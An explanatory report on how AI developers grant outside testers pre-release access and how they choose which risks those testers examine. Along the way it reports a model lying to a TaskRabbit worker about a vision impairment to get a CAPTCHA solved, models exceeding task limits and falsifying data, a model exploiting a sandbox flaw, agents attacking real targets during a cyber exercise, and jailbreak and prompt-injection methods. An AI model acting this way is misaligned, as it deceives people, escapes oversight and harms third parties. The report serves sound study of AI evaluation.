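# Outside testing of AI models before release: who gets access, when, and what drives developers' choices

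## What outside testing before release is

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and outsiders do some of that testing. These outsiders may be individual scientists, organisations that specialise in measuring AI systems, or government institutes. They look for dangerous abilities, such as giving competent help to someone who wants to make a pathogen, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to block them. Permission to use a model before its public release is called pre-release access.

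For most of the short history of outside testing before release, companies have given testers access voluntarily. They choose the testers, the version of the model and the date. Developers may involve outsiders before release mainly where this fits their own risk priorities. Checking that claim requires some terms, most of which come up in describing how a model gets from training to launch.

### One model on its way to launch

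One example of an AI model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* describes the basic training method for this family of models. The developer trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then adjusts it towards answers that human raters prefer.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment. A checkpoint can differ a lot from what customers eventually get. With GPT-4, OpenAI distinguished "GPT-4-early", which followed instructions but had minimal safeguards, from "GPT-4-launch", which it had trained further to be harmless as well as helpful. Developers also put safeguards around a model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. A tester may therefore receive an early checkpoint or the release version, with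 or without these added safeguards.

A developer's staff also test the model themselves and may use it in their work before customers can. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, has a chapter on this internal deployment. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Much of this one covers what OpenAI calls tracked categories, the risks its safety framework commits it to measure: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help build better AI. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks and on what it will do when a model reaches set levels of capability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its levels include High and Critical. Many real problems fall outside it, such as invented facts, which have a chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System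 Card* (2026) but are not among the tracked categories.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, joined the testing three weeks before launch. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before launch. The variants it tested shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. One had its biological classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full protection that customers would get.

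In one test, SecureBio asked for help getting dangerous sequences past DNA manufacturers' screening of orders. With classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, although previous pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout, so the update fixed a backup defence that matters if someone gets round the classifiers.

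Outsiders can also begin testing earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 external testers who worked from early March to late June 2024 with snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safeguard development. Since autumn 2026, a few embedded evaluators have worked inside companies, with access to some or all of what staff can see.

### Red teaming and evaluation

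An evaluation is a test with a defined method and score that measures what a model can do or tends to do. SecureBio's screening test and its Virology Capabilities Test are both evaluations. On the virology test, the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra was right on about 61% of the questions it answered, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. Such scores are useful for comparison, and GPT-6 Astra scored roughly three percentage points lower on the same test.

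Red teaming is a structured search for flaws by people who act as attackers or difficult users. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that red teamers testing the DALL-E image generators got past the defences against sexually explicit images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that only look like forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. In another case, red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked, a flaw few people would think to write a benchmark for in advance.

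Red teaming and automated evaluation inform each other. Ahmad and colleagues explain that a company can turn red teamers' prompts into an automated evaluation, then rerun it on later models with little effort. In 2024 an outside red teamer might spend about ten hours with a model, while a specialist group might spend ten thousand hours developing its evaluations. The two methods also support different conclusions. A red teamer who breaks a safeguard proves that it can be broken, but a failed attempt proves little. An evaluation covers less ground, but a low score on a good one is some evidence that the model lacks an ability.

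Neither is an audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, found that people were confused about this. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight.

### Who the outsiders are

Many outside testers are individual experts who know things that a company's own staff may not. They mostly work by hand, typing prompts and judging the answers. For GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts from fields including nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare.

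Specialist evaluation organisations have their own test suites and staff who know how to get the best performance out of a model. METR measures the length and complexity of tasks a model can complete on its own, SecureBio covers biology, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims or abilities. Government institutes do similar work with public money. The main ones are the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). The GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections on UK AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. Institutes may also get versions that the public never sees. In UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, versions of the models with their cyber safeguards disabled attacked a simulated company network.

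Second-party testing is done by outsiders whom the developer chose and authorised. Third-party testing, strictly, is done by outsiders who are fully independent of the developer. A university group that examines a public chatbot on its own initiative is a third party. SecureBio, working on an unreleased model by arrangement with OpenAI, is a second party, however free it was in its methods. Companies commonly use "third party" for both. Strict third-party testing is close to impossible before release, because outsiders cannot reach the model until the developer grants access or a law requires it.

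Independence also depends on an evaluator's financial ties to the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, and some decline the payment.

### OpenAI's three forms of assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) gives the fullest account of the different jobs outsiders do. It divides the company's work with outside assessors into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts, and treats red teaming as separate.

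In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a model's capability in some area. Before GPT-5 launched, such teams examined whether it could work unaided for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra was also independent. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of the method.

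In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders check its methods and conclusions. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Because someone could retrain it for harm, OpenAI did so itself to see whether the model could reach the High level in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Few groups outside the large companies have the infrastructure to repeat an experiment of that size, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and test records with assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed the retraining procedure in response and explained why it rejected some of the advice. METR lists a gpt-oss methodology review among its publications, along with reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

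Subject experts who probe a model rely on professional judgement. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. The specialists tried biological scenarios they had devised, then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice materially closer to competence, which a multiple-choice test cannot easily show.

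In this scheme, red teaming serves the narrower purpose of stress-testing particular safeguards in detail and supplying data for building evaluations. In 2023 OpenAI used the term for nearly everything its outside testers did, including work that would now count as expert probing or independent evaluation, and acknowledged in a footnote that it needed clearer language. The term may therefore mean different things in company documents from different years.

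The important difference between the forms, to my reader's eye at least as much as to a specialist's, is who draws the conclusion.

 

Outside testers have different roles, which a count of testers does not show. A team that runs an independent evaluation produces its own finding, which it can publish if OpenAI approves the text. A reviewer can object to the developer's reasoning but depends on evidence the developer produced. An expert on a panel contributes scores to an assessment that the developer writes.

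### Testing before release and research afterwards

Once a model is public, anyone with an account can look for faults in it. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues note that such researchers have found many kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and weaknesses in languages with little training text. Companies had often not anticipated these flaws. Researchers at this stage also test the real product, with its monitoring and its enforcement against abusive accounts. Ahmad and colleagues note that pre-release versions may lack these protections. The drawback of testing at this stage is that users already have the model.

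Testing before release can catch a fault before it affects anyone. It can also include versions that customers will never see, and some questions can only be answered by testing those versions. If a tester fails to get dangerous biology out of a public chatbot, the model may lack the knowledge or may simply be refusing to share it. Testing a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse, shows which is the case. However, early findings can become outdated, because the developer may later improve the model's abilities or add safeguards.

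Launch also changes who decides what gets tested. Before launch, the developer decides whether outside testing happens at all, except where a government agreement or a law affects the decision, and it can prevent testing by doing nothing. After launch, researchers can choose their own questions, and a company has to act if it wants to obstruct them. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited this kind of research, and that researchers risked losing their accounts. They asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

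### How the practice grew

OpenAI has used external red teams for its major launches since DALL-E 2 in 2022. In August of that year, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts to probe it.

OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up another language model on a new server. In one task, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

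ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own, but OpenAI reported major limitations in the testing. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had the version released in March 2023, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need tests of the final version and fine-tuning by ARC itself.

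*ARC Evals new report* mentions public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and ARC Evals (later renamed METR) tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. METR seems to have had no special access after that work, though by 2024 many people who followed AI safety assumed it saw new models before launch. Other specialist evaluators had little access. The one recent exception on public record was Google DeepMind, which had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including UK AISI. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, these groups had several weeks with a February 2024 checkpoint. They could turn off its safety filters, but they could not fine-tune it or remove its safety training. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all still reported some outside red teaming, but systematic evaluation by specialists had lapsed.

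Access has widened a lot since then. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside evaluations across several risk areas, and some of the testers could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. In October 2026, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. By then it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. The following month, OpenAI announced a programme of embedded assessors from four organisations, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

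Twelve research organisations that evaluate AI now form the AI Evaluator Forum. In November 2026, the forum published an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. One demand was that companies rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's members qualify, because many of them share personnel, have ties to the industry and grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk.

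## How developers decide which risks outsiders test

A company's own staff choose which risks outsiders test, usually before any outsider has used the model. An evaluator can be free to choose its methods but still be limited to the question the company set. For example, SecureBio chose how to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had already decided that biology was a risk it would track.

### From threat model to test plan

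In their 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI chooses which risks outsiders test. Staff begin with threat modelling, in which they identify, study and rank the ways a system could do harm or be attacked. They can draw on early test results that suggest where the model has become more capable, subjects that have caused problems under the company's content rules before, the circumstances of the release, and how they expect people to use the product.

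Ideally, staff then set a question or hypothesis for each area of testing. Ahmad and colleagues give its general form as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In cybersecurity, staff might ask whether the model helps an attacker find and exploit flaws in software, and whether it makes the attack faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. For bias, they might ask whether the model treats people differently by race or religion when an employer uses it in hiring. For self-harm, the suggested question is whether the model refuses to give answers that would enable it.

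These questions set the scope of the testing, which determines what expertise the company looks for. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and how the system portrayed different groups of people. An image generator can produce a convincing photograph of an event that never happened, but it is little help with a laboratory protocol.

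Staff also decide whether an area needs human testers at all. Where they trust an existing benchmark, a standard set of scored test questions, they can run it themselves. Ahmad and colleagues see particular value in outside testers where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody knows the new system well enough to design one. A company can therefore use automated tests run by its own staff even for a risk it considers very important. Companies may also keep testing in-house where intellectual property or legal problems make outside testing impractical.

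Ahmad and colleagues say that staff go first because they know the most about the model. Staff have seen the early results, know the details of its development, and have some idea of what it will be able to do. This division of labour is reasonable when a model is new, but the gap in knowledge exists partly because the company does not tell outsiders more.

Once outsiders start work, they can change the plan by narrowing a broad area or adding a new one, based on their expertise or something they find. Their instructions affect how much they can change. OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions in exploratory campaigns, but in structured ones it may specify the subjects, the threat models and how to report findings. A tester working through a fixed list of chemistry questions, for example, would probably have missed GPT-4o imitating its user's voice.

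The software testers use also affects what they test. An interface like ChatGPT's lets them move freely between subjects, while a data-labelling interface directs them to specific tasks and gives the company tidier data.

OpenAI's staff build evaluations from red teamers' findings, and these evaluations can supply some of the early results that go into the threat model for the next system. This probably makes priorities last, because a risk that experts examined in 2023 has tests, scores and a record of past problems that draw attention to it, which an unexamined risk lacks.

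### The finding by Harrington and Vermeulen

The white paper is a company's account of its own practice. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study carried out at AWO with support from the Mozilla Foundation, compares six developers from the outside: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. Harrington and Vermeulen combined desk research with interviews of outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024, and updated their survey of the companies that August. They left out Meta's Llama 2 because anyone could download it and study it without going through Meta's systems.

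A study of six companies concludes that some developers "involve external researchers in pre-release evaluations and red teaming", but "predominantly where it aligns with internal risk priorities". The study could document the practice at only three of the companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Biosecurity was a subject of outside testing at all three. There was too little public information to tell whether the other companies did the same.

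Anthropic gave Gryphon Scientific early access to its models to look for biological risks. It also commissioned experts on national security, by which it meant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, had worked with biosecurity experts and mental health professionals and was recruiting more people, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

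The evidence on OpenAI fits the finding less well. Harrington and Vermeulen list thirteen fields from which OpenAI drew its outside experts for GPT-4. These include chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, but also fairness, misinformation, economics, law, education and healthcare. In 2023 OpenAI also set up a paid Red Teaming Network and invited applications from specialists in more than two dozen fields, including child safety, biometrics and linguistics. An invitation to apply is weak evidence of what anyone tested, and Harrington and Vermeulen found no public information about the successful applicants. They name only Anthropic and Inflection when they explain the match between outside expertise and internal priorities, so the direct support for a claim about the industry comes from two companies, one of them small.

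The study also relies on public documents, so a gap in its map of company-run testing programmes may mean only that a company published little. Google, for example, has no entry in the map, yet according to another part of the study, it let UK AISI run some tests on Gemini before the model's full release.

A company's priorities are also hard to identify. If the evidence for them is the list of experts it invited, the finding that companies choose experts to match their priorities is true by definition. Inviting a child-safety group to test a model, for example, would automatically count as evidence that child safety is a priority. Testing the claim requires separate evidence of the company's priorities.

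The best evidence would be the offers to test models that companies turned down. But if a group of labour economists asked to study a model before launch and never heard back, nothing about this would appear in a system card. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that control over access lets developers favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. That is plausible, but a survey of the programmes that companies chose to publicise cannot show how often it happens.

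### Outside tests in 2025 and 2026

Safety frameworks offer a better yardstick, because a company writes down the risks it tracks before it invites anyone to test a particular model. They also set a high bar. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it wanted to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work dealt with many lesser harms.

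In its submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes testing by government institutes, METR and Apollo Research as an extra layer of validation "for key risks". For the o1 model, Apollo tested scheming, while METR tested autonomy and the ability to do AI research. OpenAI gave almost the same answer about its o3 model in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), adding a firm called Pattern Labs. The survey asked companies to name each organisation and the risks it covered, but OpenAI named the organisations and again described the risks only as "key".

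The developer can also define a risk in detail. From May 2025, UK AISI red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI specified that its own policies defined what counted as misuse. Testing on those terms can show that a safeguard fails to enforce the policy, but it doesn't assess whether the policy prohibits the right uses. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about "critical capabilities and safety mitigations".

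Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's ability to attack computer systems with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra averaged a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%, but its score for evading detection was almost the same, at 52% compared with 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it had not succeeded against fully hardened ones.

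Other outside testers examined GPT-6 Astra's behavior. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that UK AISI found the model sometimes took actions beyond its task, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when its instructions explicitly stated the limits. Apollo found that the model falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a developer of automated attack tools, to test the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

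Anthropic reports that METR's outside testing of Claude Mythos 5 supported its own conclusion on automated AI research, which was that the model remained well below the company's human engineers. UK AISI tested the same model's cyber abilities, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra brings the total to seven tests.

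| Model | Outside tester | Subject | Place among the developer's priorities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Help with dangerous biology | Tracked category | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Attacks on computer systems | Tracked category | Irregular |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Actions beyond the task | Outside the three tracked categories; a main theme of the system card | Futurum Group |
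| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Falsifying data | Outside the three tracked categories; a main theme of the system card | Futurum Group |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Prompt injection | Outside the three tracked categories; a main theme of the system card | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | Automated AI research | Severe risk that Anthropic assesses for each major model | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Attacks on computer systems | Part of Anthropic's national security testing | eWeek |

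Four of the seven tests match a severe risk that the developer had already singled out. The other three fall outside OpenAI's tracked categories but still matter to the company. The opening overview of the GPT-6 Astra card includes both alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, and robustness against attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers severe risks as California and European law define them, also covers risks from models that get around oversight inside the company. The finding therefore holds for four of the seven tests if "internal risk priorities" means only the tracked categories, and for all seven if it includes these other concerns.

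These seven tests are only part of the two companies' outside testing, and some of them may have taken place after launch. A risk that none of them covers may still have been tested by outsiders. For example, none of the five OpenAI tests concerns AI self-improvement, OpenAI's third tracked category, but METR had examined an earlier model's ability to do AI research.

The match also has more than one possible cause. METR, SecureBio and Apollo exist to study autonomy, biology and scheming, respectively, so they would presumably have wanted to test for these risks whatever the developers preferred. Companies and evaluators who worry about the same dangers will agree on what to test without either side imposing its view. Either way, neither side is likely to raise other dangers.

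Developers don't always give outsiders access to test for a risk that both consider a priority, either. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, eWeek reports, though the institute had tested Mythos 5. In between, Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations because a test of Mythos 5 had affected a real software project, where a person rejected the model's code. Outsiders had fewer chances to test for cyber risk after that incident, even though the risk had become more pressing.

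Outside evidence is most useful where the company is least certain of its own judgement. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at its CB-1 level, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and judged that the model fell short of CB-2, which concerns new ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A second opinion could have changed the classification, whereas METR's result on AI research supported a clear-cut conclusion.

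Testers can also find things that have little to do with what they were asked to test. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but reported it.

### Children, mental health, languages and bias

Developers have also asked outsiders to examine harms that fall well short of catastrophe. Inflection used mental health professionals, and OpenAI used fairness experts. Harrington and Vermeulen record that Anthropic worked with Thorn on child safety, ISD on election integrity and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. Anthropic also tested models in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay with two Singaporean bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation. Some of Anthropic's work may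 have taken place after release, because the company commissions such experts throughout a model's life.

These examples fit a looser version of the claim, in which outsiders work on whatever worries the company about a particular product. People could reach Pi through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook Messenger. A company that offers a friendly chatbot there can expect some users to confide in it when they are in distress, so it has a use for mental health professionals. Likewise, a company that sells to customers in many countries has reason to check more than American English. If this version is right, outsiders are least likely to test the risks that worry neither the company's safety staff nor its product teams.

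In July 2023, seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered a wider range of risks. Harrington and Vermeulen summarise one as a promise to test systems before release, partly with outside experts, for significant risks such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and broader societal effects. "Societal effects" is so vague that almost any test would satisfy it, so a company could keep the promise by spending a year on pathogens and running one small exercise on bias.

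The GPT-6 Astra card shows that a company can take a social risk seriously and still test for it mainly on its own. OpenAI measured how the model treats users under 18 in six areas, and it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods or dangerous challenges. OpenAI also tested the model on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. It describes these as its own evaluations and mentions no outside tester for them, but for prompt injection it reports Gray Swan's tests as well as its own.

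OpenAI had built protections for teenagers into the model's training and added others around it. But it brings in specialist evaluators for the risk categories in its framework, which is designed around harms that could kill thousands of people, and harm that reaches young people one conversation at a time does not fit easily into it. OpenAI may also trust its own tests here more than it would in a field with no benchmark. By the reasoning of Ahmad and colleagues, that leaves less need for outside testers.

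Access to data also affects which risks outsiders can test. OpenAI built its under-18 tests partly from difficult examples in real use. Outsiders would struggle to do the same, because developers shared no information about usage trends when Harrington and Vermeulen surveyed them in 2024. A child-safety group testing how a chatbot handles teenagers' questions has to guess what teenagers ask or collect conversations from volunteers, who are least likely to share the embarrassing or alarming ones.

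OpenAI's under-18 scores measure how well the model follows standards for teenagers that OpenAI itself wrote. A model could follow them perfectly and still do something a child psychologist would forbid, if the standards allowed it. OpenAI also warns that these tests concentrate on difficult cases, so the scores do not show how often such problems arise in ordinary use. In its 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI gave protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for bringing in assessors. That reason fully applies here, because OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the examples and did the scoring.

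Harrington and Vermeulen would give developers less control over which topics outsiders study. They propose an independent body that could help select researchers for work before and after release, with staff who understand both social impact research and red teaming. They also describe an earlier proposal by Liang and colleagues for a review board. Researchers would send the board their goals, the kind of access they needed and an ethics statement, and the board would recommend proposals to the developer. The developer could still refuse, but refusing a specific request that others had judged worthwhile is harder than never receiving one. A record of such refusals would supply the evidence missing from the 2024 study.

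### OpenAI's priorities for outside assessors

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published a document describing what it wants outsiders to examine. Its author, Lama Ahmad, leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts and was also first author of the 2024 white paper. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work.

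One of the areas is the safety case, an argument that a company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. OpenAI builds this argument from safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test. For example, a company might claim that a model with its biological classifiers switched on will not give a novice useful help with growing a pathogen. Whoever makes the claim should state which risks and circumstances it applies to, what it assumes and where it stops holding. The safety case must include the remaining uncertainty and risk.

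OpenAI wants several assessors to each examine the parts of these arguments that match their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case. They would also check whether training rewards deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) or bypassing restrictions. The work covers training, evaluation and internal use as well as public release.

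Another area is the safeguard stack, all the layers of protection around a model. Assessors would try to get past it with jailbreaks and see whether it stops people from gaining dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks. They would do this with grey-box access, which lets them see some but not all of the system's workings. OpenAI also wants authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how AI agents interact with access controls, sandboxes and detection systems.

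OpenAI's conditions for how outside testing is done include strong arrangements for independence, scientific rigour, sound security and a clear division of responsibilities, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI新举措*. Developers would also have time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

Compared with the 2024 white paper, this plan gives outsiders a larger role in judging the company's reasoning. In 2024 a red teamer typically looked for harmful behaviour in a chosen subject. An assessor of a safety case can object that the evidence is weak, that staff ignored a condition or that the argument depends on a doubtful assumption. OpenAI says it wants assessors to "identify risks we may have missed". Yet the company still writes the safety case, and an assessor who spends four months checking its claims may have little time left to consider which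 claims it should include. Whether assessors identify missed risks will depend largely on whether they are allowed to report that the list of risks is incomplete, and whether they have the time and access to find out.

The first assignments under this approach came in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the brief for Apollo, which is to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can show that any of these claims is false, but all four concern the same kind of risk.

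METR will examine an OpenAI training run for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI selected the run, which is its largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour). The two organisations agree on access, resources and security. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and decides which kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

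## What a developer gains and loses by granting access

OpenAI could search its own training run for misbehaviour without METR. Involving METR takes staff time and shows outsiders how the company trains its models, so OpenAI presumably expects something in return. The same is true of any developer that gives outside testers access to an unreleased model.

### What outside testers add

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives reasons for its members' use of outside assessors that largely match OpenAI's three forms of assessment: outsiders supply missing expertise, check the developer's methods or run their own tests.

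The most obvious gain is expertise the developer lacks. Most machine-learning researchers do not know which laboratory step people usually fail at when they try to grow a pathogen, so they cannot tell whether a model's help matters. Some of the relevant knowledge is also classified, so a company may have neither the data nor the people to test for a risk.

Outsiders can also improve the evidence for a launch decision. If a company's tests put a model just below the level at which it could do AI research on its own, an assessor can rerun them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that reruns often expose problems, such as mistakes in the original set-up or scores that shift when a prompt is slightly reworded. A reviewer can also question what a test measures. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to retrieve hidden data from a computer system, and success may reflect skill at solving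 puzzles more than the ability to attack real networks.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that giving evaluators more access reduces both false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overestimate one. A false positive is expensive for a developer, which may hold back or restrict a product unnecessarily. Better testing therefore has some commercial appeal even to a company that cares little about safety.

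A developer's staff may also miss problems for reasons that more expertise would not fix. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. They add that a company racing to launch may press its safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early. As evidence that outside testing helps, they cite problems that UK AISI and US CAISI found and developers fixed before release, though the companies' own staff might have found some of these with more time.

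Developers may also gain trust by granting access. Brundage and colleagues expect independent scrutiny to reassure business customers and government buyers, and to help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. It might also help with insurance, since some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI because they cannot estimate the risk. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand. The paper's argument also depends on developers having customers to reassure, and Safe Superintelligence, one of its examples, does not yet prioritise selling anything.

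Some of the trust a careful developer earns also benefits its rivals. An accident at one firm can damage a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did to nuclear power, so a developer that prevents one protects its rivals too. Rivals that skip outside testing can make similar safety claims while spending less.

### Leaks, secrets and staff time

Charnock and colleagues divide the drawbacks of granting access into security risks and demands on staff. The security risks grow with access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its classifiers learns which attacks get past them, and those findings would be very useful to an attacker if they leaked. Even output probabilities, which a model uses to choose each word, can reveal details of its internal design. In an extreme case, a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

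Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, such as how a developer trains a model to refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely, but a developer may still worry about losing an advantage that cost a great deal of money to build. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers also feared leaks about what their new models could do and therefore expected strict confidentiality from testers.

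To grant access, staff have to set up accounts, prepare documents, answer questions and supervise the work, often while preparing for a launch. Few employees know how to give outsiders secure access, and those who do may be busy. A longer evaluation can also delay the release. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a company's tests can take a lot of computing power, and that some tests depend on methods the company is unwilling to reveal.

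Finally, the tester may find something that embarrasses the developer. Charnock and colleagues list damage to the company's reputation among the risks of access. For the public, though, such findings are often the most useful result of a test.

Other industries have ways to reduce most of these drawbacks. The evaluator can send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so nobody outside the company holds a copy. Evaluators' accounts can expire automatically and give access only to the files each person needs, and the developer can log what they do. Companies can keep their most sensitive documents in a reading room on their premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest saving staff time by appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and by adopting common standards, so that the two sides do not have to negotiate every detail each time. Brundage and colleagues note that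 companies already show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the penetration testers they pay to break into their systems.

These remedies have drawbacks. Setting up a secure reading room or checking people's backgrounds takes staff time, which companies are also trying to save. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, but a developer cannot always predict what an assessor will need to find a fault the developer has missed. Brundage and colleagues compare the problem to arms control, where the facts that would convince an inspector are often the ones a country most wants to hide.

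Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires. But these voluntary assessments are evidence only for the access that companies already grant. A developer that lets evaluators send prompts to a model for a week has shown that it considers that access worthwhile, but it may still be in its interest to refuse them a month with the model's internals.

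### When the test itself is dangerous

A test can also endanger people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, UK AISI was running a cyber exercise in which AI agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

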